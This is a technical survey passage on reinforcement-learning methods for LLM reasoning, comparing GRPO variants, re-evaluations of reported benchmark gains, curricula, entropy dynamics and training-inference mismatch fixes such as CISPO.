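In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept dividing by the standard deviation but computed it over the whole batch, typically 1,024 answers or more. The basic version of their method subtracts the batch's average reward and needs only one answer per problem. A second version, for harder reasoning tasks, subtracts the group's average before dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

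Suppose a batch contains just two problems with eight answers each. The model gets four right on the first and one on the second.

| Method | Problem 1: right / wrong | Problem 2: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 / −1.00 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| REINFORCE++, batch average | +1.48 / −0.67 | +1.48 / −0.67 |
| REINFORCE++, group average | +1.18 / −1.18 | +2.06 / −0.29 |

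The last row is Dr. GRPO's row multiplied by 2.36. Every problem in a batch shares the same divisor, so this version of REINFORCE++ weighs problems against each other exactly as Dr. GRPO does, and only the overall scale changes from batch to batch. In the basic version, a group with no right answers would still get negative advantages, and a group with no wrong answers would get positive ones. For a problem the model can never solve, these updates are pure noise, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero.

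Hu and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding the group's standard deviation. They prove that it biases the advantage, though their proof assumes normally distributed rewards rather than passes and fails. They also warn that the advantage becomes very large when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. This cannot happen in a small group with pass-or-fail rewards, since the largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. It can happen with graded rewards. If seven answers earn 1.00 and one earns 0.99, GRPO gives the last an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed and the others had passed. DAPO's length penalty could create such groups among correct answers, but dynamic sampling filters groups by correctness, so it discards them.

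The experiments slightly favour REINFORCE++. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve contest problems by writing and running Python code. The version of REINFORCE++ with the group average had a mean score of 24.1% across five contests, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. About 70% of the lead over GRPO came from one contest, AIME 2025, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024.

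Another test used only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for training. GRPO reached 95% on them and 0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40% of AIME 2025 and GRPO almost none. So GRPO memorised more in this test, but few developers would train on only 30 problems.

Unlike DAPO and Dr. GRPO, REINFORCE++ also keeps a KL penalty, but it replaces GRPO's estimate with half the square of the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. If a sampled token's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its reference value, GRPO's penalty pushes it back up with a gradient 99 times that of the token's log-probability, compared with 4.6 times for the new penalty. This makes training less vulnerable to a few rare tokens. Because the penalty differs as well as the normalisation, the comparison with GRPO may not isolate the effect of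 normalisation.

### Conflicting advice

By the spring of 2025, a team starting a training run could find published support for several incompatible settings.

| Choice | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO | REINFORCE++ (group average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide advantages by | group standard deviation | group standard deviation | nothing | batch standard deviation |
| Average the loss over | each answer, then the group | all tokens | a constant length | each answer |
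| Zero-variance groups | keep, no signal | replace | keep, no signal | keep, no signal |
| KL penalty | yes | no | no | yes, new formula |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both drop GRPO's per-answer average and give tokens in long and short answers equal weight within a group. Their developers disagreed more about whether longer answers were desirable. Liu and colleagues, who developed Dr. GRPO, counted it as a success that answers stopped growing, while Yu and colleagues welcomed growth in DAPO's answers as room for more complex reasoning, provided that it stayed orderly.

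Dr. GRPO and this version of REINFORCE++ give problems the same relative weight when normalising, while GRPO and DAPO weight them differently. None of these papers could settle which approach is better. DAPO's stepwise test never removed the division by each group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues removed it together with the length division, so it is unclear which change shortened the answers, although removing the length division is the more likely cause. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested such choices separately in one codebase and found that the better setting often depended on the starting model and the difficulty of the training problems.

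## April 2025 to October 2026: re-evaluations question the reported gains

By April 2025, many groups had published small reasoning models with reported gains from reinforcement learning. Most had tested them on benchmarks as small as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and each group used its own software, sampling settings and number of attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested the models under uniform conditions, and many of the gains shrank or disappeared.

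### Retesting released models

They first ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because chance in sampling 30 independent answers cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Changing the hardware shifted a model's average score by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Some of that shift may be sampling noise, since chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages.

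Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested each model ten times on AIME with the same software and hardware. The models in the table all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain (points) | AIME 2025 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 | 21.3% | −1.0 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 3.3 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
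| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 | 27.0% | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 | 30.3% | 8.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the gains on AIME 2024 all lie within the range of the backbone's individual runs. That comparison is too harsh, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. The standard error of each gain is about 2 points, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the three largest gains. On AIME 2025, however, most of STILL-3's gain disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only model in this group with robust improvements.

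Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 79.4% on MATH-500, the usual 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 64.3% for its base model. On AIME 2024 it averaged 28.0%, below the 43.3% its developers had reported from a single run, and on AIME 2025 it gained only 0.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with PPO, showed the clearest gains, rising from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025.

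### The noise in a 30-problem test

For a model that answers half the problems correctly, the standard error of one AIME run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. This figure includes chance variation both in the model's sampled answers and in which problems the examiners set. Suppose the model always solves ten of the 30 problems, never solves another ten, and solves each of the rest half the time.

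| Source of error | One run | Average of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | 5.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Choice of problems | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Both | 9.1 points | 7.5 points |

Testing two models on the same problems cancels much of the error from the choice of problems, because both get the same easy and hard ones. The remaining error from sampling the models' answers gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 7.5 points with one run each, which is larger than the typical claimed gain of 2 to 5 points. Averaging 32 runs per model reduces the standard error to 1.3 points.

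Averaging over seeds cannot show whether the gain would hold on other problems or whether a second training run would reproduce it. The 20 seeds in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test changed only the answers of models that were already trained, so the test does not measure variation between training runs.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several deliberately bad rewards. Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

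| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The same bad rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

A random reward is unrelated to the answer, so it should raise each token's probability as often as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues think that clipping upsets this balance. A token sampled at probability 0.85 can fall below the lower clipping limit of 0.68, but it can't reach the upper limit of 1.02 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore blocks only decreases for this token, and the policy drifts towards outputs that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math already often reasoned by writing code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, and Shao and colleagues suggest that this increase raised the score.

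Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that scores stayed flat under random rewards with RLOO but could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO, which supports the idea that something in PPO and GRPO causes the drift. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that clipping is responsible. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose when they switched it off. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is less convincing, because under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages out, while even a small bias can build up.

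In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the model, it reproduced none. They then trained Qwen on newly generated long arithmetic problems. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined performance. These results are good evidence that memorization contributed to the gains on MATH-500, but the arithmetic experiment does not isolate its effect, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new to the model.

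Qwen's memorisation of MATH-500 cannot be the whole explanation if random rewards also help other models. Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training collapsed. They argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. In their formula, however, the average damage equals the useful signal that correct rewards would have provided. The formula can explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

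Much of the gain may also come from learning the expected format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt, without training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. That gain is larger than the one from random rewards but smaller than the one from training on the same example. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with such examples.

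The cause was still disputed in October 2026, when *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviewed the evidence and noted that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. Whatever the cause, a 20-point gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence for a new trick unless the gain also appears with other models or on newer problems.

### Can the base model already solve the problems?

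*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared trained models with their base models on pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

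Lucky guesses could inflate such scores. Guessing at random among AIME's 1,000 possible answers gives a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a full set of tests.

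Yue and colleagues also trained the same model with PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO in one codebase. On 821 test problems, all six pass@1 scores were within 1.3 points of each other and more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. On this evidence, the choice of algorithm mattered little, and all six left much room for improvement.

Hochlehnert and colleagues dispute that training narrows what a model can solve, because they saw no consistent loss at up to ten attempts. But ten attempts are too few to test the claim, and some of their results fit the pattern Yue and colleagues found, in which the base model catches up as attempts increase. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 over the model it was trained from shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence of new ability. On their arithmetic problems, Qwen trained with correct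 rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. However, in Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up.

Training length may also matter. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Researchers at Nvidia claimed in 2025 that it can, based on ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs. If they are right, the pattern Yue and colleagues found applies to short runs, not to reinforcement learning in general.

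A higher pass@1 is valuable even if the model gains no new abilities, because a user with no way to check answers cannot pick the one correct solution out of 256.

### GRPO against fine-tuning on correct answers

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, a simpler method might do the same. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared this method with GRPO and recorded the hypotheses, predictions and criteria for success before training began.

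Chaudhry used both methods to train Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 100 computer-generated counting puzzles, with three seeds for each setting. One set of puzzles was easy and another was mixed. A third, the selected set, contained the 73 mixed puzzles that the base model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes over the data for fine-tuning on each set, but used a single published recipe for GRPO. Poorly chosen settings for fine-tuning are therefore unlikely to explain a GRPO lead. The base model scored 67.3% on 300 test puzzles.

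| Training puzzles | Fine-tuning on correct answers | GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Selected | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Only the comparison on selected puzzles was preregistered, and in that comparison GRPO sampled 19,200 answers while the other method had 14,016. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results, but both methods had the same number of answers in those. GRPO's answers hit the length limit more often. Even when Chaudhry counted every truncated GRPO answer as wrong and every truncated answer from the other method as right, GRPO led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

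Selecting puzzles of suitable difficulty gave the simpler method none of GRPO's advantage, though Chaudhry had predicted it would give most of it. Sampling new answers from the improving model in three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its more frequent sampling, or its higher learning rate.

GRPO did not widen the range of puzzles the model could solve. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0% of a 100-puzzle sample, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. In a single run, a random reward lowered the score to 47.7%, so that run did not show the effect seen in Qwen2.5-Math.

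The experiment used one small model, one type of puzzle and a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The fine-tuning data came mostly from easy puzzles, and the resulting models scored about the same as the base model. GRPO beat this version of the simpler method, but one that sampled new answers at every step might have come closer.

### How large a gain must be

Chaudhry's results across seeds give a rough estimate of the variation between training runs, which most evaluations leave out. The standard deviation among GRPO runs was 0.5, 1.7 and 3.9 points on the three puzzle sets, or about 2 on average. If runs on competition mathematics vary as much, the difference between two methods trained once each has a standard error of 2.8 points from training alone. Including the 1.3 points from sampling 32 answers per AIME problem raises it to about 3.1.

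The smallest gain such a test can detect on those 30 problems is about 6 points, using the usual threshold of two standard errors. The gain must be larger to support a claim about new problems, because improvements often vary across problems. If a 5-point gain came from three problems whose pass rates each rose by 50 points, the choice of problems would add a standard error of 2.7 points and raise the threshold to about 8 points. Most claimed gains of 2 to 5 points are too small for a single such comparison to confirm. Even on the same 30 problems, detecting a 2-point gain would take about ten training runs per method.

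## February to October 2025: choosing problems, ordering them and limiting length

In 2025, some researchers adjusted GRPO's formula, while others changed which problems the model trained on, their order, and how long its answers could be. Several of the latter group's recipes brought gains of 10 points or more, well above the noise in a single comparison. The causes of those gains are harder to identify, because the recipes often also used more compute, new problems or text from a stronger model.

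### Why problems of middling difficulty teach most

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, and it learns far more from some of the remaining problems than from others. In the earlier one-parameter model, the gradient at a pass rate of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so a step of size $\eta$ moves the parameter by $\eta\,p(1-p)$. Each unit of movement raises the pass rate by $p(1-p)$, so the expected gain is $\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5.

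| Pass rate | Gain relative to 50%, plain gradient | Gain relative to 50%, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% or 70% | 71% | 77% |
| 10% or 90% | 13% | 22% |
| 5% or 95% | 4% | 8% |

This calculation assumes that practice on one problem helps only with that problem. The model may learn a method from a hard problem that works on many others, so the best mix could have a success rate below 50%. *ReNCE* (2026) reports that training only on problems where at least half of the current rollouts are wrong works significantly better than dropping only zero-variance groups.

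### Filtering before training and during it

Before training, a developer can have the starting model attempt every problem several times, then discard those that are too easy or too hard. This is simple, but the difficulty labels are noisy and go out of date as the model improves. With eight attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight 43% of the time, and the filter would then discard the problem as unsolvable. Filtering during training, as in DAPO's dynamic sampling, uses the current policy's rollouts, so the labels stay current, but it discards some of the generated answers.

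Noisy difficulty labels may do little harm. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a difficulty filter flagged 404 of 1,023 training problems in at least one of five repetitions, but only 218 in all five. Removing the larger set lost 5.5 times as much of the expected learning signal as removing the smaller one. Yet average scores over five training runs with each filter differed by only 0.25 points on one test and 0.01 on another.

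### DeepScaleR: short answers first

DeepScaleR, from February 2025, limits the length of answers and raises the limit in stages. Luo, Tan and colleagues started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and trained it on about 40,000 competition problems. The limit was 8,000 tokens at first, 16,000 from step 1,040 and 24,000 from step 1,520. Short answers take less compute to generate, and because a truncated answer counts as wrong, the model first learns to finish within 8,000 tokens.

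The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, though Hochlehnert and colleagues later measured 37.0% under their uniform conditions. Training took 3,800 A100 GPU hours, compared with the 70,000 or more that Luo and colleagues estimated for repeating R1's training on a model of this size. Staging accounts for only part of the difference, because they based the estimate on about 8,000 steps and a context of at least 32,000 tokens throughout. The later stages raised the length limit and also doubled the rollouts per problem from 8 to 16. JustRL, a later recipe, omits such stages.

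### POLARIS: harder problems and higher temperatures

An, Xie and colleagues found in *POLARIS* that DeepScaleR's recipe brought little improvement to stronger Qwen3 models, and sometimes made them worse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems soon had an average reward above 0.7, which suggested that the problems were too easy for it. They compared three training sets for this model: all 40,000 problems, the 26,000 it had failed at least once in eight attempts, and the 19,000 it had solved at most four times. The set of 26,000 worked best. The hardest set was also the smallest, so its weaker result may be partly due to a shortage of data.

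POLARIS filters the problems again after each training stage, removing those on which the model's accuracy is above 90%. Where possible, it also keeps a correct answer to each problem from earlier epochs, and substitutes it for one of the wrong answers if all eight new rollouts fail.

The other main change is raising the sampling temperature at each new stage. An and colleagues did this to restore variety, measured as the share of distinct four-word sequences in the rollouts, which fell during training. They used temperatures of 1.4, 1.45 and 1.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This worked better than keeping the temperature constant.

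The smaller model, trained from Qwen3-4B, scored 81.2% on AIME 2024 and 79.4% on AIME 2025. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists official scores of 76.0% and 67.3% for Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size and did not have this additional training. An and colleagues report that training took ten days on 32 H800 GPUs, or about 7,700 GPU-hours.

Part of the final score came from adjusting how the model encodes token positions after training, which raised accuracy on answers longer than 32,000 tokens from 26% to over 50%. POLARIS also raised the length limit in stages, from 40,000 to 48,000 to 52,000 tokens, but its developers warn that a short first stage is risky and advise starting with the full length if compute allows.

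### Entropy and the score it predicts

POLARIS's temperature changes are one response to entropy collapse. Lost variety is not the only problem that comes with it: *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severe the collapse, the less well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how closely scores follow entropy. They trained 11 base models from four families without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. A two-parameter curve fitted the relation between the score $R$ and the entropy $H$:

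$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

When entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its predicted ceiling of $b - a$. If $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.55$, reducing entropy from 1 to 0.5 (in natural-log units) raises the score from 14% to 30%, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 raises the score only from 38% to 40%. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the final score 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, gave the same curve for the same model and data.

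The fit does not prove that a model trades entropy for a higher score. Entropy falls and the score rises during training, so a smooth curve would link them even if neither affected the other. In one experiment by Cui and colleagues, an entropy bonus of the right size kept entropy stable but did not improve the score over the other runs, which counts against the simplest causal explanation. Chen and colleagues, in their work on random rewards, note that other researchers have improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy. Cui and colleagues don't regard the relation as universal.

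Their explanation of why entropy falls is more specific. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each action, one policy-gradient step changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

where the covariance is taken over actions sampled from the policy. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and one of them earns a reward of 1. If the likely token is right, the covariance is +0.036 and entropy falls. If the rare one is right, it is −0.036 and entropy rises. A competent model's likely choices are usually right, so entropy tends to fall. The covariance was also higher on easy problems, which gives another reason to filter them out.

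*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested the approximation on 44 intervals between saved versions of models and found that it predicted the direction of change in 42.

A few tokens have much higher covariance than the rest. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to limit these tokens' effect on the update. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a random sample of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov penalises the policy for moving away from the one that generated the samples, but only on the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

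| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with DAPO's higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The 2-point gain for the smaller model could be variation between training runs. The larger model's 6.4-point gain is more convincing, though its GRPO baseline was weak. That baseline scored 21.8% on AIME 2024 with answers limited to 8,192 tokens, while DAPO's developers got 30% from plain GRPO with a model of the same family and size.

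Clipping and temperature also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it, which supports DAPO's decision to loosen only the upper limit. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) gives a theorem that training on samples drawn at a temperature above 1 raises entropy in relative terms, and that a temperature below 1 lowers it. By that theorem, POLARIS's temperatures favoured higher entropy throughout training for its smaller model, but not in the first stage for its larger one.

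### QuestA: hints from a stronger model

Filtering out hard problems saves compute, but a model can't learn to solve a problem it never practises. QuestA instead makes hard problems easier by adding part of a solution to the prompt. If a solution needs two steps and the model gets each right once in a hundred tries, it needs about 10,000 attempts to succeed without help, but only about 100 if the prompt includes the first step.

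Li and colleagues first trained Nemotron-1.5B, a mathematics model from Nvidia, separately on about 4,000 easy and 4,000 hard problems. Training on the easy problems lowered the model's pass@k at large k, while training on the hard ones raised it, though progress was slow.

QuestA selected 26,000 hard problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The hint was the first half of the solution for 100 training steps, then the first quarter for the next 1,900. Without hints, Nemotron solved 25% of the problems in all eight attempts. This rose to 27% with a quarter of the solution and 68% with half. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, all tested without hints.

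| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (Nemotron-1.5B) | 53.1% |
| 2,000 steps without hints | 60.4% |
| 2,000 steps with half the solution throughout | 60.3% |
| 1,100 steps, half then a quarter | 61.1% |
| 2,000 steps, half then a quarter | 63.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on hard problems accounted for 7.3 of the 10.1 points, and the hints added the other 2.8. If training runs vary as much as Chaudhry's did, 2.8 points is only about one standard error for a comparison of single runs. However, the run with the hint schedule scored higher on all five benchmarks and passed the no-hint run's final score in little more than half the steps. Across the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the number of problems that the model failed in all 32 attempts fell from 11 to 5.

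QuestA's hints contained text from R1, a much stronger model, so the method combines reinforcement learning with a little learning from a teacher. Any gain from the hints is therefore not purely an effect of ordering. A developer training the strongest available model would need another source of solutions.

### ProRL and BroRL: more steps or more rollouts

A KL penalty would hold the model close to its starting point over thousands of training steps. ProRL, Nvidia's method for long runs, therefore resets the reference model periodically, so that the penalty limits only how far the model moves after the last reset. ProRL also uses dynamic sampling and DAPO's higher upper clipping limit.

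*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been through 3,000 steps of ProRL and had stopped improving. It compared two runs, both with a longer context than before. At each step, one run kept 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems, and the other used 512 rollouts for each of 128 problems.

| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
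|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 133.8 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 122.8 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 173.8 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to correct tokens that no rollout contains. An update can accidentally lower the probability of these tokens, and more rollouts leave fewer of them unsampled. Their proof covers a single update in which each token is either right or wrong, so it is only weak evidence about long solutions.

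A simpler explanation is that BroRL used the hardware more efficiently. Generating many answers to the same prompt nearly doubled the number of samples per second, and dynamic sampling kept 62% of them instead of 41%. By the step counts in the table, the 512-rollout run had trained on twice as many useful answers after 122.8 hours as the other run had after 133.8. It also used a higher learning rate. Getting more training out of the same GPU time is a real gain, but these results don't show that a model learns more from 512 rollouts on one problem than from 16 on each of 32.

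The gain was also small. With each method at about 140 hours, BroRL led by 0.33 points across more than 10,000 individual test results. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the significance test accounts for chance variation across problems, not across training runs. Small gains are expected this late because ProRL's improvement was roughly proportional to the logarithm of training time. On that pattern, 100 steps after the first 3,000 would bring about a twentieth of the gain from doubling the training time.

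### Testing the order alone

Measuring the effect of ordering requires holding the rest of the recipe fixed. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, report a positive result on GSM8K with three seeds. They re-estimated each problem's difficulty as the policy changed and compared two curricula. One always used problems of medium difficulty, and the other moved through five bands from easy to hard. The staged curriculum reached 65.9% in the fourth band, compared with 64.5% for the fixed one, but fell to 64.1% in the fifth. The benefit therefore depends on stopping at the right time, since completing all five stages gave a slightly worse result than using medium problems throughout.

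Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering problems from easy to hard. They used artificial arithmetic and logic problems, whose difficulty is known exactly, and gave every schedule the same number of updates. The table gives GRPO scores on one kind of arithmetic problem, for models trained on problems of one to five steps and tested on problems of at least 11.

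| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

On the hardest problems of a second kind, random order scored 1 or 2 points higher for three of these models. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also found that uniform mixing did better overall than either easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order.

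Transfer between problems may explain why random order does so well. On the second kind of arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B initially solved 10% or fewer of the harder training problems, yet training in random order raised this to at least 94%. A random mix always contains some easier problems that provide a signal, and what the model learns from them evidently helps with the harder ones. A curriculum helps more when nearly every problem is too hard, as in QuestA, or too easy, as in POLARIS.

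Mordig and colleagues compared final scores, so a curriculum could still speed up training. That would agree with Khatri and colleagues, who found that curricula mainly change compute efficiency and have little effect on maximum performance.

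## June 2025 to 2026: new importance ratios and repairs to numerical mismatch

DAPO and most of the recipes that followed it kept GRPO's importance ratio and changed other parts of the method. Developers who trained larger models for longer found that the ratio itself often caused training to collapse. From June 2025 they published new ways to compute or limit the ratio, as well as repairs to the software that computes the probabilities in it.

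### Why ratios move away from 1

Repeated updates on the same batch make its rollouts out of date, which pushes importance ratios away from 1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports 16 rounds of updates per batch. Other systems also update the model's weights while it is still generating a rollout. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that each training step took more than twice as long without these mid-rollout updates.

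The ratio also drifts because laboratories use separate programs for sampling and training. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers quickly, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both use the same weights and, in theory, perform the same calculation, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Most disagreements are tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in an August post that for certain tokens one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines a sentence from Qwen3-8B in which the engines nearly agree on most words. After "The problem states", however, the inference engine produced "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

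The full ratio is the product of the two effects:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.10, the training engine gives it 0.15 with the same weights, and an update raises the 0.15 to 0.18. The update ratio is 1.2, the mismatch ratio $k$ is 1.5, and the full ratio is their product, 1.8. The usual implementation of GRPO clips the update ratio and leaves out the mismatch ratio. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) measured the two parts separately and found that a correction that works for one can fail for the other.

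### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A rounding error that would shift a probability slightly in an ordinary dense model can make the router pick a different expert, sending the token through different parameters.

Updates also change which experts are active. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer mixture of experts from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each update changed about 10% of the experts active for a given answer.

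*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two engines' probabilities token by token. In a dense model, the differences stayed close to zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also close to zero, but a few were enormous, and these were more common when the engines chose different experts in more layers. Multiplying each token's gradient by $k$ would remove the bias on average, but a handful of tokens would dominate the update. In one trained model, the average of $k^2$, which governs the noise, was above 20, compared with 1 for no correction.

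### CISPO and GSPO

MiniMax found that GRPO failed to teach its M1 model to reason at length because of clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, were rare in the base model. Their importance ratios were already high after the first update on a batch, so clipping removed them from later updates. DAPO's higher clipping limit helped less in this setting.

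MiniMax's replacement, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), gives each token the objective

$$\text{sg}\big[\min(\rho_{i,t},\, c)\big]\; A_i\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $c$ is a cap and sg means that the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. Where PPO and GRPO remove a clipped token's gradient, CISPO only stops its weight from growing.

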